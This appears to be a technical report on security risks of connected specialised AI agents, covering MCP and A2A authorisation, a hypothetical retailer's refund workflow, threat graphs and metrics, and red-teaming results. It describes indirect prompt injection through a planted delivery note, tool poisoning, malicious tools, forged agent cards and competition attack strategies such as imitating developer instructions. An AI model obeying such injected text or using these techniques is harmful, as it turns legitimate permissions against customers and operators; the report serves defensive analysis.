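# Security risks of specialised AI agents and of the APIs that connect them to general-purpose models

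## What specialised agents are and how they connect to general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is a large AI model that people can use for many tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents or writing code. Its developer usually runs it in a data centre, and other organisations reach it over a network through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. An AI agent is software in which such a model chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools, for example to search a database or issue a payment. A specialised agent handles one kind of task and has the tools, data and permissions for it.

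Many organisations now run several specialised agents alongside a general-purpose model and connect them all through APIs. Each connection carries instructions, data or credentials, so a poorly secured one can let an attacker do anything the agent behind it is permitted to do. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can send something to it or take something from it, and every new agent or link adds more of them. But dividing work among agents can also limit what each one is able to do, so risk does not necessarily rise in proportion.

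The term "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges. Its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide that began as internal advice for one company's engineers, distinguishes agents from plain models by what surrounds the model. A plain model turns text into more text, whereas an agent reads from many more sources and triggers activities with side effects. More sources give strangers more places to write something that the model will process, and side effects mean that a wrong output can move money or delete a file.

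### Why organisations divide the work

An organisation has several practical reasons to divide work among specialised agents instead of giving one agent every tool it owns. Models work better when the text they process is fairly short, according to *Agentic AI and Security*, so a narrow task with a few relevant tools tends to go more smoothly than a broad one. Separate agents can also work in parallel. Different teams or vendors may own different parts of a job. For example, a shop might buy its refunds agent from a payments firm that does not want to reveal how the agent works.

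Security is another reason to use specialised agents. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task needs. *Agentic AI and Security* applies this principle to what the software writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hidden instruction, collect secrets and send them out. Splitting the work so that no stage has all three blocks this attack, at least within one agent.

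In the guide's worked example, however, a person reads the notes that pass from one stage to the next. If software forwards them automatically, text from an untrusted source can travel through one agent and reach another that holds the sensitive data. Dividing the work therefore gives each agent fewer permissions but creates more links between agents, and how much it helps depends on how well the organisation secures each link.

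### A refund request, step by step

A hypothetical retailer has a general assistant on its website. The assistant is an orchestrator, which means it divides tasks among specialised agents, in this case one each for orders, refunds and customer records. The assistant and all three agents use the same hosted model from an outside provider. A customer signs in, writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

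The rest of this report refers mainly to two kinds of credential, API keys and OAuth access tokens. An API key is a fixed secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The program instead receives an access token, which is usually short-lived and limited in scope, and presents it to the API. A thief can often use a stolen token too, but only until it expires and only for the access it covers.

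| Connection | Contents of the request | Credential | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's browser to assistant | The complaint and the order number | Session token from the customer's login | API for outside callers |
| Any of the four agents to the model | The retailer's instructions, the conversation so far, a list of available tools or agents | Internal key as far as the retailer's gateway, then the provider's API key | Model API |
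| Assistant to orders agent | Task: find the order and its delivery status | Access token for the orders agent | Agent-to-agent |
| Orders agent to order database | Tool call with the order number | Access token that permits reading orders | Tool |
| Assistant to customer-records agent | Task: confirm that the order belongs to this account | Access token for the customer-records agent | Agent-to-agent |
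| Customer-records agent to customer database | Tool call with the account number | Access token that permits reading this record | Tool |
| Assistant to refunds agent | Task: return £40 to the original card | Access token for the refunds agent | Agent-to-agent |
| Refunds agent to payment system | Tool call with the order number and amount | Access token that permits refunds on this order | Tool |

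The model's row covers ten calls. Each of the three specialised agents calls the model once to choose a tool and again to turn the result into an answer, while the assistant calls it at the start and after each agent's reply. The kettle example also involves three exchanges between agents, three tool calls and one exchange with the customer, which brings the total to seventeen. The software around the model holds the credentials and makes the calls. The model only produces text that names a tool and the values to send to it.

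### The model API

Each request to the model API contains the text the model should work from, and the response is also text. When a retailer's agent handles a refund, for example, its last request includes the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's complaint, her order and parts of her account record. The provider identifies the retailer by its API key, which shows which organisation is paying for the call, but not which customer it is for and often not which agent sent it.

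An agent can call the provider directly or go through an intermediary. A model gateway is a server that an organisation runs between its agents and several model providers. It lets the retailer cap spending, keep logs and switch providers in one place. It also often holds the API keys for all the providers, so anyone who breaks into it obtains them all. A third-party router, or relay, forwards requests similarly but belongs to an outside company, which can read the traffic and may be able to alter it.

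### The tool interface

When the orders agent looks up the kettle, it calls a tool. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such calls, in November 2024 (Agentic AI Foundation). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this standard. It may be a small script on the same machine or a connection to a large cloud service. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but this is only a rough guide to how many servers are in use.

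MCP distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host, here the orders agent, is the application that manages the conversation with the model, and it runs a separate client for each server. The architecture page of Model Context Protocol makes isolation a design principle: a server should receive only the context it needs and should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host has to enforce this. The order database thus receives an order number but not the complaint. The results that servers return are less isolated, because the host gathers them and the model can receive text from one tool alongside text from every other.

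A tool call is a short message containing the tool's name, the values to send to it, and the name and version of the calling program. Since the July 2026 revision, requests no longer rely on a continuing session, and each one repeats the tool's name in a header so that a gateway can allow or block the call without reading the message body. The calling program supplies its own name, so only a credential can prove its identity.

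Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version of rules that have changed repeatedly, authorisation is optional. Where a web-based server does use it, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token, and the server refuses. The refusal points to an authorisation server and can list the permissions, or scopes, that the call needs.
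2. The user approves the access, and the authorisation server issues an access token for that one MCP server.
3. The client sends the token with every request. The MCP server must check that it is the intended recipient of the token, and it must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass them on.

This sequence lets an agent act for a user without holding the user's password or a long-lived API key, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). WorkOS sells login software and so has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is sound. MCP servers that run as local programs do not use this sequence and instead take their credentials from the machine's environment.

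The MCP rules also advise clients to request only the scopes they need. If a call fails for lack of permission, the client can send a new request that combines the additional scopes with those it requested before. This keeps earlier functions working, but a long-running agent's permissions tend to accumulate because nothing in that step removes any.

### Links between agents, and to outside callers

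The assistant could pass work to the orders agent through a vendor's own link within one company's software. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different makers pass work to each other. Google announced it in April 2025. It then moved to the Linux Foundation, reached a stable version 1.0 in March 2026, and moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

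The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* mainly uses four objects. An agent card is a published file that lists an agent's skills, its network address and the forms of login it accepts. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for authorisation, and an artifact is what the task produces. The receiving agent is opaque, meaning that the caller cannot see its tools, memory or plan. Ghumare treats this opacity as the whole difference between A2A and MCP, with MCP covering how an agent uses a tool and A2A covering how an agent delegates work to another agent. In the refund example, the assistant delegates over A2A, and each specialised agent then uses MCP to reach its own database. Opacity suits a vendor with trade secrets, but it also means the assistant cannot directly check how the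 refunds agent arrived at its answer.

The A2A specification requires encrypted connections in production and requires the receiving agent to authenticate every incoming request. The organisation that runs the agent decides what each caller may do. An agent can also pause a task until it receives a further credential or a human approval; the refunds agent might do this for any refund above £200. If its client is also an agent, that client can pass the request for a credential or approval further up the chain. If the credential is sent back down the same chain, each agent along the way may be able to read it, so the specification recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it over a separate, secure channel.

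Outside callers reach an agent through its own API. For the retailer, this is the service behind the chat window, but it could also be an A2A address. Microsoft (2026) offers packages that let developers publish an agent so that any compatible client, in any programming language, can find it and exchange messages with it. A customer's shopping agent could then request the refund without anyone typing a message. The retailer may use the same protocol internally. In that case, an internal agent differs from a public one only in who can reach its address, and a mistaken network setting can expose the internal agent to outside callers.

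### Five ways in which an interface is insecure

The retailer in the table has been careful. Each of the failures below takes away one of its checks.

1. No authentication: the interface accepts requests without checking who is calling. Anyone who finds the address of the refunds agent can request a refund.
2. Authorisation that does not check the individual request: the interface establishes who is calling, but not whether this caller may do this particular thing. A signed-in customer changes the order number and receives a stranger's order.
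3. Credentials that are too broad or too long-lived: the orders agent only looks up orders, yet its token also permits refunds and never expires.
4. Input accepted as instruction: text that should serve only as data changes what the agent does. A delivery note in the order record leads the model to redirect the refund to another card.
5. Responses accepted without proof of origin: the recipient acts on a reply without evidence of who sent it or whether someone altered it on the way. A forged agent card sends the assistant's refund tasks to an attacker's server.

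Missing authentication, unchecked requests, overly broad credentials and unverified origins were problems in web services long before language models, and engineers know how to fix them. They recur in agent systems partly because the new standards allow them. MCP makes authorisation optional. One of the sample A2A servers that Ghumare reproduces runs with authentication switched off, which is harmless in a tutorial but risky if someone deploys a copy.

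The check on the individual request is easy to get subtly wrong. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare (2026) warns that having a task's identifier should not be enough to access the task. An agent should also give the same answer for a task that does not exist as for one the caller is not allowed to see. If the answers differ, an outsider can try different identifiers and learn which are real.

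A2A offers partial proof of an agent card's origin. The agent's owner can sign the card, and clients are advised to verify the signature before trusting the card, but neither step is mandatory. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. As Ghumare stresses, the retailer must still decide separately whether that holder deserves its business. The signature also does not cover the answers that the agent later sends. For those, the client depends on its encrypted connection to the right server.

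### How data becomes instruction

Prompt injection is a failure that comes from the way models work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious text, from indirect prompt injection. In the indirect form, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

*Agentic AI and Security* explains that an agent's software puts instructions, user messages and tool results into one growing document, and the model generates a suitable continuation. The software may wrap a tool result in a notice that the contents are for information only, but the notice is more text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

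Suppose that an attacker places an order with the retailer and writes a delivery note that reads like a decision by the retailer's staff to refund a different card. When somebody later asks about the order, the orders agent requests the record with a valid token. The database returns the record, including the note, and the agent's software adds it to the model's input. If the model treats the note as an instruction, its answer reports an approved refund to the new card. The assistant forwards that answer to the refunds agent, again with a valid token, and the refunds agent calls the payment system, all without failing an authentication check.

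Researchers have demonstrated attacks with this structure on real products. *Agentic AI and Security* describes one in which support tickets from the public went automatically into a company's internal issue tracker. An attacker could write a ticket that led an employee's agent to copy secrets into a comment that outsiders could read.

Conventional software once had a similar flaw. Websites that pasted a visitor's text into a database command let attackers add commands of their own. Engineers dealt with this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. According to *Agentic AI and Security*, language models have no rigorous equivalent of this separation. Some developers train models to rank instructions by their source, and others add filters for suspicious text, but the Frontier Model Forum classifies model-level failures as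 probabilistic and hard to predict.

Limits outside the model, such as permissions, affect how much harm an injection can do. In the Forum's comparison, an injection that does little in an agent with narrow permissions could leak data from an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials. The injected text influences what the agent attempts, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on the agent's credentials. An overbroad token, which is an ordinary fault, can therefore matter more than the wording of the attack.

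A successful injection often produces a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The problem is decades old and also occurs in software without AI. If the refunds agent checks only that a request comes from the assistant, and not which customer made it, a customer can get a refund on somebody else's order. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers the problem in MCP proxy servers, which connect an agent to another company's API.

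A blog post, *Why MCP security is different*, attributes the problem to the protocol itself, arguing that an MCP server cannot identify which user began a request. That claim is too strong under the July 2026 rules, because a token can tie the call to a user if the server uses the optional authorisation and the client has obtained the token on that user's behalf. The criticism still applies to servers without authorisation and to agents that use one service credential for every customer. A token that covered only the signed-in customer's orders would prevent the refunds agent from accessing other customers' orders, whatever the delivery note contained.

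## What threat models say about more agents and more links

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what those attackers can already do, what they want and which defences they would have to get past. Engineers usually write one before they choose defences, because a refunds agent needs different protection against a dishonest customer than against a dishonest employee. Threat models are based on reasoning rather than measurement, so the retailer can use one to trace how an attack would get from a delivery note to a payment, but not to find out how often that will happen.

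### Attackers and assumptions

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a "systematisation of knowledge" paper that organises existing research, sets out a threat model for agents that use tools. The model has five classes of attacker, and the retailer in the refund example could face all five. An outsider types requests to the assistant like any customer. A malicious content provider writes something that an agent later reads, such as a product review, and may never contact the retailer. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component that the retailer installs. An insider misuses direct access to instructions or credentials. The fifth attacker takes over an outside service that the agents already trust, such as a courier's tracking API.

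Dehghantanha assumes that the developer means well but is not a security expert, that some basic defences exist, and that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The last assumption is deliberately pessimistic and makes security depend more on the software around the model. A system's "trusted computing base" is the set of components whose failure would undermine every other protection. For agents, Dehghantanha includes the credential store, the software that checks and runs tool calls, and the model's weights and standing instructions. Specialised agents in one company often share these components, so eight agents may still depend on a single credential store.

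### The causal threat graph

The threat model includes a causal threat graph, a diagram of how one compromised part of a system leads to the next. Each node is a stage in the agent's work or a state of the system. An edge runs from one node to another if the first can influence the second. The analyst labels each edge with the attacker's technique and with whatever must be true for the technique to work. Defences also go on the edges, since each defence works by blocking one. For the false refund, the graph has four edges:

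1. Delivery note to orders agent: the attacker uses indirect prompt injection, which requires that the agent's model reads the note.
2. Orders agent to assistant: the false approval travels in the agent's answer, which requires that the assistant accepts free text.
3. Assistant to refunds agent: the assistant asks for the refund, which works if the refunds agent trusts every request from the assistant.
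4. Refunds agent to payment system: the payment goes through if the agent's token covers refunds to a new card.

If the payment system only ever refunds the original card, the fourth edge disappears and the attack fails, whatever happened at the first three.

To compare systems, Dehghantanha proposes the Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED), the smallest number of edges between any untrusted input and any privileged action:

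PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and all privileged actions π

The delivery note is four edges from the payment. The customer's complaint is also untrusted, but it goes straight to the assistant and is only three edges away, so the retailer's PED is 3. If one agent did the whole job, the complaint would be two edges from the payment. By this measure, dividing the work puts one more barrier between untrusted input and the payment.

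Adding links can have the opposite effect, because a new link can shorten the shortest path through a graph but never lengthen it. If the retailer lets the refunds agent read customers' emails directly to save time, the PED falls from 3 to 2 and the extra barrier is gone.

But PED is a crude measure. In its basic form it weights every edge equally, although three unguarded steps may protect the retailer less than one guarded step. It also ignores the number of paths, so a system with a single three-edge route to the payment scores the same as one with fifty such routes. Dehghantanha proposes several other metrics that cover some of what PED leaves out.

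| Metric | Definition | What it would measure at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Action Rate | Share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a rule | How many of 100 hostile delivery notes lead to a wrong refund |
| Policy Adherence Rate | Share of all actions that comply with the rules | How many lookups, messages and refunds followed policy |
| Out-of-Role Action Rate | Share of actions outside the agent's assigned tools and values | How often the orders agent tries to issue a refund |
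| Retrieval Risk Score | Average riskiness of the documents behind an answer, weighted by how much the answer relies on each | How far a decision rests on text from strangers |
| Time-to-Contain | Time from the start of an incident until a person or program stops it | How long false refunds continue |
| Patch Half-Life | Time until half of the vulnerable installations have a fix | How quickly shops with the same faulty refunds agent update it |
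| Cost-Exploit Susceptibility | Expected financial loss to an attacker over a fixed period | Model fees and refunds lost per day of attack |

The Policy Adherence Rate and the Unsafe Action Rate can give very different impressions of the same agent. If an agent takes ten actions in each of ten tests and breaks a rule once in each of two tests, its Policy Adherence Rate is 98% but its Unsafe Action Rate is 20%. The Out-of-Role Action Rate suits specialised agents best, because they have few legitimate actions and any other action is easy to spot. It can't detect harmful actions by an agent with every permission, because no action is out of role for that agent. These metrics are still proposals, and Dehghantanha leaves tests in real multi-agent systems to future work.

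The paper also describes five common attack paths, including the multi-agent hop, in which a compromised agent sends malicious prompts or forged messages to its peers. Without defences such as authenticated messages, the compromise can spread across a network in a few hops. Dehghantanha grades sources from A (peer-reviewed, with materials that others can check) to D (industry reports). The evidence for attacks through tools and retrieved documents is mostly grade A or B, but the evidence for defences against multi-agent threats is largely grade C, which covers preprints and similar work.

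### Four entries from the OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of important software risks, worked with more than 100 contributors to produce a Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). The list reflects expert judgement, so an entry shows that practitioners worry about a failure but does not show how common that failure is. Four of the ten entries are most relevant to how agents connect.

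**Identity and Privilege Abuse** covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited access, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, describes a coding agent with a powerful token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. During a handoff, the token leaks to an orchestrator that should have fewer permissions. An attacker then gets the orchestrator to make a private code repository public.

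**Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities** arise because agents load tools, prompts and even other agents while running, often without verifying them. Developers of conventional software usually choose outside components before release, but an agent may pick up a new tool in the middle of a task. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool's output suggests follow-up steps, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. OWASP's announcement of the list (2025) cites an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server as a real case.

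**Insecure Inter-Agent Communication** means that an attacker can forge, alter or replay messages. The simplest of these attacks is replay, in which the attacker records a valid refund request and sends it again. Sotiropoulos's example is a fake A2A agent that uses a copied agent card to receive instructions meant for the genuine one. The entry covers missing encryption, missing authentication and missing "semantic validation", a check that a message makes sense for the task. Without that check, a genuine orders agent can pass on a false approval over a secure connection.

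**Cascading Failures** can happen without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert and begin shutting systems down, causing an outage. Similarly, if a stock agent at the retailer wrongly reported a recall of all kettles, the refunds agent might start paying customers back while a purchasing agent cancelled the next delivery.

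Concerns like these were less developed two years ago. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists many risks from general-purpose AI but has no entry on specialised agents or insecure APIs. The nearest entry concerns "growing integration and interconnectivity with external tools and plugins", which exposes a system to harmful outside inputs. An entry on finance describes how unreliable data fed to one forecasting agent could mislead the many agents that depend on its forecasts. The paper presents APIs mainly as a protection, because a developer who offers a model only through an API can monitor its use and cut off abusers.

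### How the number of links affects the odds

A simple calculation shows why extra links worry security engineers. The probabilities and harm figures in this and later calculations are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose the retailer expands from three specialised agents to eight. A hub has 8 links, one between the assistant and each agent. In a full mesh, each agent can message the other seven directly, which takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 links, not counting the assistant. If each link has a 2% chance of a security failure over some period, for instance because someone switched off a login check, and links fail independently, the chance of at least one failure among n links is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 15% for the hub and 43% for the mesh.

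The gap widens as the system grows, because a hub's links increase in proportion to the number of agents, but a mesh's increase roughly with the square of that number. With 16 agents, the hub has 16 links and a 28% chance of at least one failure, while the mesh has 120 links and a 91% chance.

These figures count failures but don't measure the losses they cause. A broken link between two agents that look up opening hours does the retailer very little harm. The calculation also omits a weakness of the hub. Because every link ends at the assistant, an attacker who controls it can send requests to all eight agents without any further failure.

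### A shared model and a shared gateway

The assumption of independence fits the retailer poorly because its agents all use one model and one gateway. If an attacker finds wording that makes the model follow malicious instructions, the same wording may work on every agent. A break-in at the gateway affects every agent at once. Configuration mistakes also tend to repeat, because one team may set up every link from the same template.

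Each link has about a 2% chance of failure in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in how much of that risk the links share. In the middle row, a shared component has a 1% chance of failing, which would make every link fail, and each link also has a 1% chance of failing on its own.

| Source of the risk | At least one failure, hub | At least one failure, mesh | All 8 hub links fail together |
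|---|---|---|---|
| Each link separately | 15% | 43% | Less than one in a trillion |
| Half shared, half separate | 9% | 25% | About 1% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Sharing makes it less likely that anything fails but far more likely that everything fails together, so a calculation that assumes independent failures overestimates the first risk and underestimates the second. In the bottom row, extra links don't change the chance of failure, and the retailer should worry more about its gateway than about adding a ninth agent.

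Gipiškis and colleagues also list the risk that systems built on a few large models may all fail in the same way. They were mainly concerned with bias, but the reasoning also applies to security. The retailer could reduce this shared risk by running its refunds agent on another provider's model. Some risk would remain because, as Gipiškis and colleagues note, attacks developed on openly available models sometimes work on closed ones too.

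### When a malicious message spreads

A malicious message can also spread from agent to agent if each one that accepts it sends it on. Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, this is the number of others that an affected agent reaches, multiplied by the chance that each of them passes the message on. The message tends to spread if the result exceeds 1. If that chance is 0.3, the message tends to spread when each affected agent reaches five others (5 × 0.3 = 1.5) and die out when it reaches three (3 × 0.3 = 0.9).

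This threshold describes averages in a large network. Even at 1.5, the message dies out by chance about a third of the time, because the first few recipients may all ignore it. At 0.9, it still reaches an average of ten agents, including the first, before it stops, and the retailer has only eight. In a system this small, being below the threshold offers little protection, and it matters more whether the message can reach an agent that moves money.

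The layout also affects how malicious messages spread. In the mesh, a compromised agent can message seven others, producing 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 new cases on average, well above the threshold. In the hub, it can message only the assistant, which must accept the message before any of the other seven see it. Each round trip through the assistant produces 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63 new cases on average, so the message tends to die out. But if the assistant forwards everything, the average rises to 2.1, the same as in the mesh. Dehghantanha reports early experiments in which malicious messages spread between agents, but the rate in any real system depends on its models and its checks.

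### The case for narrow agents

The calculations so far count every link as a danger but leave out the alternative to links, a single agent with every permission. Such an agent has no internal links to attack, but anyone who manipulates it can use all of its permissions.

Suppose the retailer's system has eight permissions and the misuse of each causes one unit of harm. If one agent holds all eight, reads text from strangers and has a 5% chance of being compromised, the expected harm is 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 units. If each permission instead belongs to a separate agent, and only three of the eight agents read text from strangers, each of those three still has a 5% chance of being compromised, but a successful attack causes only one unit of harm. The expected harm is then 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 units. Splitting the permissions raises the chance that at least one attack succeeds from 5% to 14%, but cuts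 the expected harm by more than half.

Which design is safer depends on whether a compromise spreads from one agent to the others. Let r be the chance that a compromised agent can get any given one of the other seven to misuse its permission. The expected harm is then roughly 0.15 × (1 + 7r), which reaches 0.40 when r is about 0.24. In this example, the retailer is better off with narrow agents if r is below that value and with the single agent if r is above it.

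Dehghantanha also recommends narrow permissions to limit damage. Gipiškis and colleagues add that a short list of allowed actions limits accidents as well. Sotiropoulos recommends separating agents into segments and setting rate limits to contain the damage when an agent fails.

The argument for narrow agents holds when each agent has its own credentials and never inherits another's, and when the agents that read text from strangers cannot take harmful actions. The links should carry data that software can check, such as an order number and an amount, instead of free text. Dehghantanha recommends structured tool calls, with software rejecting any that do not fit the expected form. The receiving agent must also be told which customer a request is for, or it can become a confused deputy.

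More links mean more risk when these conditions fail. If the agents share one powerful token, or trust any message from inside the company, an attacker can break in at any of eight places and reach the same permissions. Dividing the work can also make an attack harder to notice. Dehghantanha describes attacks in which one tool prepares the way for another and each step looks harmless. If every agent keeps its own log, nobody may see the whole sequence.

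A real system may well meet some of the conditions and not others. For example, the retailer might give each agent a separate token but keep all the tokens in a single token store. This would protect the retailer against a manipulated agent, but not against a thief who gets into the token store.

### Whether more capable agents are safer

A more capable model may be better at recognising a malicious instruction hidden in a delivery note. But its owner is also likely to trust it with more permissions, and it can do more harm with them if an attacker still manages to manipulate it. For example, a weaker agent might get stuck halfway through a six-step fraud that a stronger one would complete.

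The expected loss from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the loss if it does. Suppose a new model cuts the chance of success from 20% to 5%, and the retailer responds by raising the agent's refund limit from £100 to £1,000. The expected loss per attack rises from £20 to £50, even though a smaller share of attacks succeeds. If the retailer had kept the limit at £100, the expected loss would have fallen to £5.

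Attackers can also try more than once. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. At 20% per attempt, the chance is 99%. Reducing the success rate per attempt from 20% to 5% therefore protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying. This is a good reason to follow Dehghantanha's advice that testers run each case several times and count it as a failure if any run fails.

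Greater capability can bring new weaknesses. Gipiškis and colleagues noted in 2024 that models that accept longer inputs were vulnerable to a new attack, which puts many examples of the behaviour the attacker wants into a single request. They also argued that more autonomous systems keep the risks of less autonomous ones and add others. Newer models may resist that attack, but they also accept more kinds of input and work for longer without supervision.

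To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the effects of a model's skill and its permissions separately. They could give an older and a newer model the same tools and permissions, adapt their attacks to each, and compare the Unsafe Action Rate and the damage. They could then keep the model fixed and widen its permissions. If attack success rates fall faster than the damage per successful attack grows, more capable agents reduce the risk. Laboratory tests cannot show which permissions organisations grant as models improve, so researchers would also need records of permissions, attacks and losses from systems in use.

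A similar experiment could test the effect of dividing work among agents. Testers would split the same set of permissions across one, four or eight agents, connect the agents through a hub or in a mesh, and repeat the attacks both with all agents using the same model and with agents using different models.

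## Laboratory attacks on single agents and on connected agents

Researchers usually test how easily an attacker can manipulate an agent by attacking it in a simulated workplace. They give the agent a job, rules, and tools that behave like real ones but change nothing outside the simulation. Then they assign a legitimate task, such as summarising the morning's orders, and plant a malicious instruction in something the agent will read while doing it. They decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack, such as a call to the refund tool with the attacker's card number. They repeat the trial many times because a model can respond differently to the same input.

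The usual result is an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried

Papers differ in what they count as one attack when they calculate a success rate. If a tester sends the orders agent ten versions of a malicious delivery note and one of them works, the rate is 10% per message and 100% per target. The rate per target is more useful to the retailer if an attacker can place any number of orders, while the rate per message is more useful if the first suspicious note gets the account closed. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made on each target.

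### A public competition against 22 models

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the event as the largest public red-teaming competition up to then. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the organisers did not reveal which model each agent used.

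The competition had 44 scenarios, each with its own agent, simulated tools, rules and goal for the attacker. In one, a user tries to get a medical assistant to show him another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent has information that its user is 14 and must not buy him a gun. Participants could type their attack into the chat or hide it in data that the agent would read, such as a log file. An automated judge assessed each attempt, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute could settle appeals.

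Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues mainly report successes as a share of user sessions, which gives 12.7%, since a session could include several attempts. They also counted by target, which gives 100%, because participants repeatedly broke every model on every targeted behaviour.

The route of the attack made a large difference.

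| Attacker's aim | Direct attack, success per session | Indirect attack, success per session |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a prohibited action with a tool | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Pursue an unauthorised objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| All aims | 5.7% | 27.1% |

For prohibited actions, indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. Part of the gap may exist because the scenarios that allowed indirect attacks were also easier in other ways. But the gap is large enough to matter for specialised agents, which seldom interact with the public and receive most of their input from tools and other agents. The retailer's orders agent has no chat window, so nearly all the hostile text that reaches it will arrive indirectly.

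After the competition, Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which had not taken part. With one attack per behaviour, models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the figure for most models was close to 100%. Because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once, these results apply to an attacker with a good stock of proven methods rather than a beginner.

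If every behaviour were equally hard to bring about and each attack were independent, a 20% chance of success with one attack would rise to 89% over ten. If the models had defended well against some behaviours and badly against others, the success rate would have levelled off well below 100%. For most models it did not, so repeated attacks could bring about all but a few of the behaviours.

Many of the attacks also worked on models they weren't written for. Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker only had to change the goal, worked for 58% of behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Running its refunds agent on a second provider's model is therefore less useful to the retailer, because the two models won't fail independently.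 A second model from the same family would probably help least.

Several of the most common strategies disguised the source of a piece of text. Some attackers wrote text that looked like the developer's standing instructions. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, as if it had already considered and approved the request. Still others pretended that a new session had begun under different rules. All of these strategies exploit the model's inability to reliably separate instructions from data.

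Newer agents are also vulnerable to such attacks. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) reports attack success rates from 40% to 75% on ClawSafety, a benchmark of 120 adversarial scenarios for personal agents such as OpenClaw. These rates are higher than the competition's 27.1% for indirect attacks, but the attacks and scoring differ, so the comparison does not show that agents have become easier to manipulate.

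### Tools that attack the agent

An attacker can also publish a tool and wait for someone to install it. Each MCP server sends the agent descriptions of its tools, which the model reads to decide which tool to call. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction in a description. For example, a user may install what appears to be a currency converter, but its description contains an instruction to fetch a private file before converting anything.

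MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025, tested this attack on 20 agents with 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. According to *The Model Context Problem*, a newsletter article about MCP security, the attack succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, in 72.8% of cases. It also succeeded in more than 60% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4.

Malicious code inside a tool runs once the agent has chosen the tool, without having to persuade the model as a poisoned description does. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack through a malicious tool needs three things to happen: a user installs the tool, an agent selects it for a task, and the code does its damage. Earlier research had concentrated on installation and selection, so *MalTool* studied the code.

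A tool normally has access only to the values that the agent sends it, not to the user's request or the results of earlier tool calls. But a tool that runs on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to files, which can include the agent's memory, documents and stored passwords or API keys. Even if the conversation is isolated, as MCP recommends, a converter that receives only an amount and a currency could still read the file where the agent's credentials are stored.

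Hu and colleagues list 13 malicious behaviours. Five steal or misuse information, such as credentials or the agent's memory. Four tamper with data or bring in outside code, and the other four make the system slow or unusable, for instance by encrypting its files. The researchers then had coding models write tools that did these things, and used a program to check whether each tool worked and differed enough from the others. The models had safety training, yet a working tool cost on average between about one and three US cents on the four commercial models they report.

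They produced 1,300 purely malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. They also collected 10,573 real tools from public directories, inserted malicious functions into 5,727 of them and kept the remaining 4,846 unchanged for comparison. The altered tools are more worrying for a buyer than the purely malicious ones because they still work as advertised.

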